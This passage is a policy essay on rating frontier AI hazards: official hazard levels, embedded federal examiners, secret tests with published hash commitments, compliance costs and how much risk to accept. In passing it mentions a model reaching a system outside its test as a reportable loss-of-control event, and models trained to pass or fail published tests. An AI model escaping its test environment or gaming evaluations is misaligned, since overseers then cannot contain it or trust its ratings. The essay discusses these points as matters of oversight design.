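A government could respond in stages, first demanding more information or testing, then imposing safeguards, monitoring and conditions on release, and eventually restricting a developer's access to computing power or placing the technology under stronger public control. Microsoft wants legislators to grant these powers in advance so that officials don't have to invent them during a crisis. But its summary doesn't specify which test results would lead to which measures, so developers can't plan for the consequences of a result and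 forecasters can't predict them.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned American proposal, would have the standards agency NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies jointly define official AI hazard levels and the safeguards for each. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

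Federal examiners would work inside the leading AI companies, as they already do at large banks and nuclear power plants. They would have full access to models during development and check whether the safeguards matched each model's level. The proposal would make companies liable for knowingly hiding serious risks, but it describes this liability mainly for AI used in military and intelligence work. A developer that gave too low a level to a model meant for the general public might therefore face a weaker penalty or none.

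This scale is modeled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Unlike readiness levels, both link a hazard to specific safeguards. But both rate things that change slowly. A nuclear facility's category depends largely on how much radioactive material it holds, which inspectors can measure. A laboratory's biosafety level depends on which organisms it handles and what it does with them, and a known virus usually stays about as dangerous from one year to the next.

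An AI model has no such inventory, and computing power is a poor substitute. The same model can also become more dangerous when someone gives it better tools. Official AI levels would therefore need an expiry date, or a rule for reopening the rating when the model or its tools change.

Even with those problems, official levels would have a big advantage over company thresholds. Developers define dangerous hacking ability differently, if at all, so a forecast about one company's threshold means little for the others. With a common scale, a forecaster could ask when an American model will first reach cyber level 3, and the company that built the model couldn't change the definition. Examiners who saw models during training could also date when a model reached each level more accurately than outsiders who see only the finished product.

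### Are official levels premature?

In *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, comments on another federal framework. It objects that experts have no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, AI that improves itself, or even help with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The framework would have had a government centre develop these methods later, together with the companies the centre was measuring. The institute also worries that if Congress cancelled state laws first and the federal tests took years, there would be no working rules in between.

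Six months looks very short. AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy, which tests only one kind of cyberattack. Tests for biological weapons are even slower, because a proper laboratory trial needs dozens of participants and a whole summer.

But the agencies don't have to finish every part at once. Cyberattack is the best place to begin, since evaluators already have realistic tests and models that pass them. For loss of control, agencies could start with a list of reportable events, such as a model reaching a system outside its test, and define levels once they had more cases. If the agencies wait for complete agreement, companies will keep using their own thresholds in the meantime.

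### Secret tests and public ratings

If a government publishes its tests, developers can train their models to pass or fail them. Publishing the details of a biology test could also help the people it is meant to stop. So official raters will keep many tests secret, and outsiders won't be able to check the ratings.

Some of this secrecy is avoidable. The agency could publish the rating, its date, the number of attempts and the budget, which reveal little to an attacker. It could also prove that it hadn't altered a secret criterion after seeing the results. Before testing, it would run the document containing the criterion through a secure successor to SHA-1, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and publish the string. Changing a single word would produce a different string, so a judge with permission to read the document could later confirm that it was the original. Someone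 independent would still have to assess whether the criterion was any good.

Secrecy is more worrying when the rater is under pressure. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the US government's AI testing centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were reporting informally to a White House office, though this doesn't show that anyone changed a result. A government may want a model released because it is competing with China, or may want to keep a hacking ability for its own spies, so moving the rating from a company to an agency replaces one set of motives with another. Two raters with different motives, such as an agency and an outside organisation, would be safer than either alone.

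### Who pays

Official ratings could become expensive if every government wants its own. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that differing state rules are costly and confusing, and that a single federal law should replace them. Microsoft makes a similar argument about rules that differ between countries, and wants governments to accept each other's tests when the methods are equivalent.

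The tests are probably a small part of the total cost. Safeguards and delays cost more, as OpenAI found with Astra. A large company can absorb those costs more easily than a small one, so strict rules might also protect the leading developers from competition. Limiting the full process to models near a dangerous level would help. The European code already allows simpler procedures for smaller companies, though a small company's model can be just as dangerous as a large one's.

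### How much risk is acceptable

Even perfect tests wouldn't settle where to set the levels. Suppose evaluators agree that there is a 10% chance that a model could enable a serious attack, and that safeguards costing $50 million would prevent it. On a simple comparison of costs, the safeguards are worth buying if

p × H > C

where p is the probability, H is the harm they would prevent and C is their cost. An official who values the harm at $2 billion would require them at any probability above 2.5%. Another who values it at $200 million would wait until the probability reached 25%. Both accept the same evidence, but at 10% only the first would act. Much of the difference may come from how they value deaths, or how they weigh a small chance of catastrophe against the benefits of the model.

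Developers currently make most of these choices. *Guardrails for growth*, a House of Commons committee report (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), lists ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety. The first is the need to define harms and acceptable risks. The second is a lack of legal powers to access models, so AISI can test them only if developers agree.

Elected officials have a better claim than companies to decide how much risk the public should bear, but they are poorly placed to judge whether a model can break into a browser. NASA's 1989 scheme separated a component's rating from the rule on what level it needed before it could fly. An AI law could likewise have technical staff rate what a model can do and legislators decide in advance which safeguards each level requires. The raters would still know how much the safeguards for a higher level would cost, so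 they would need protection from the people paying for them.
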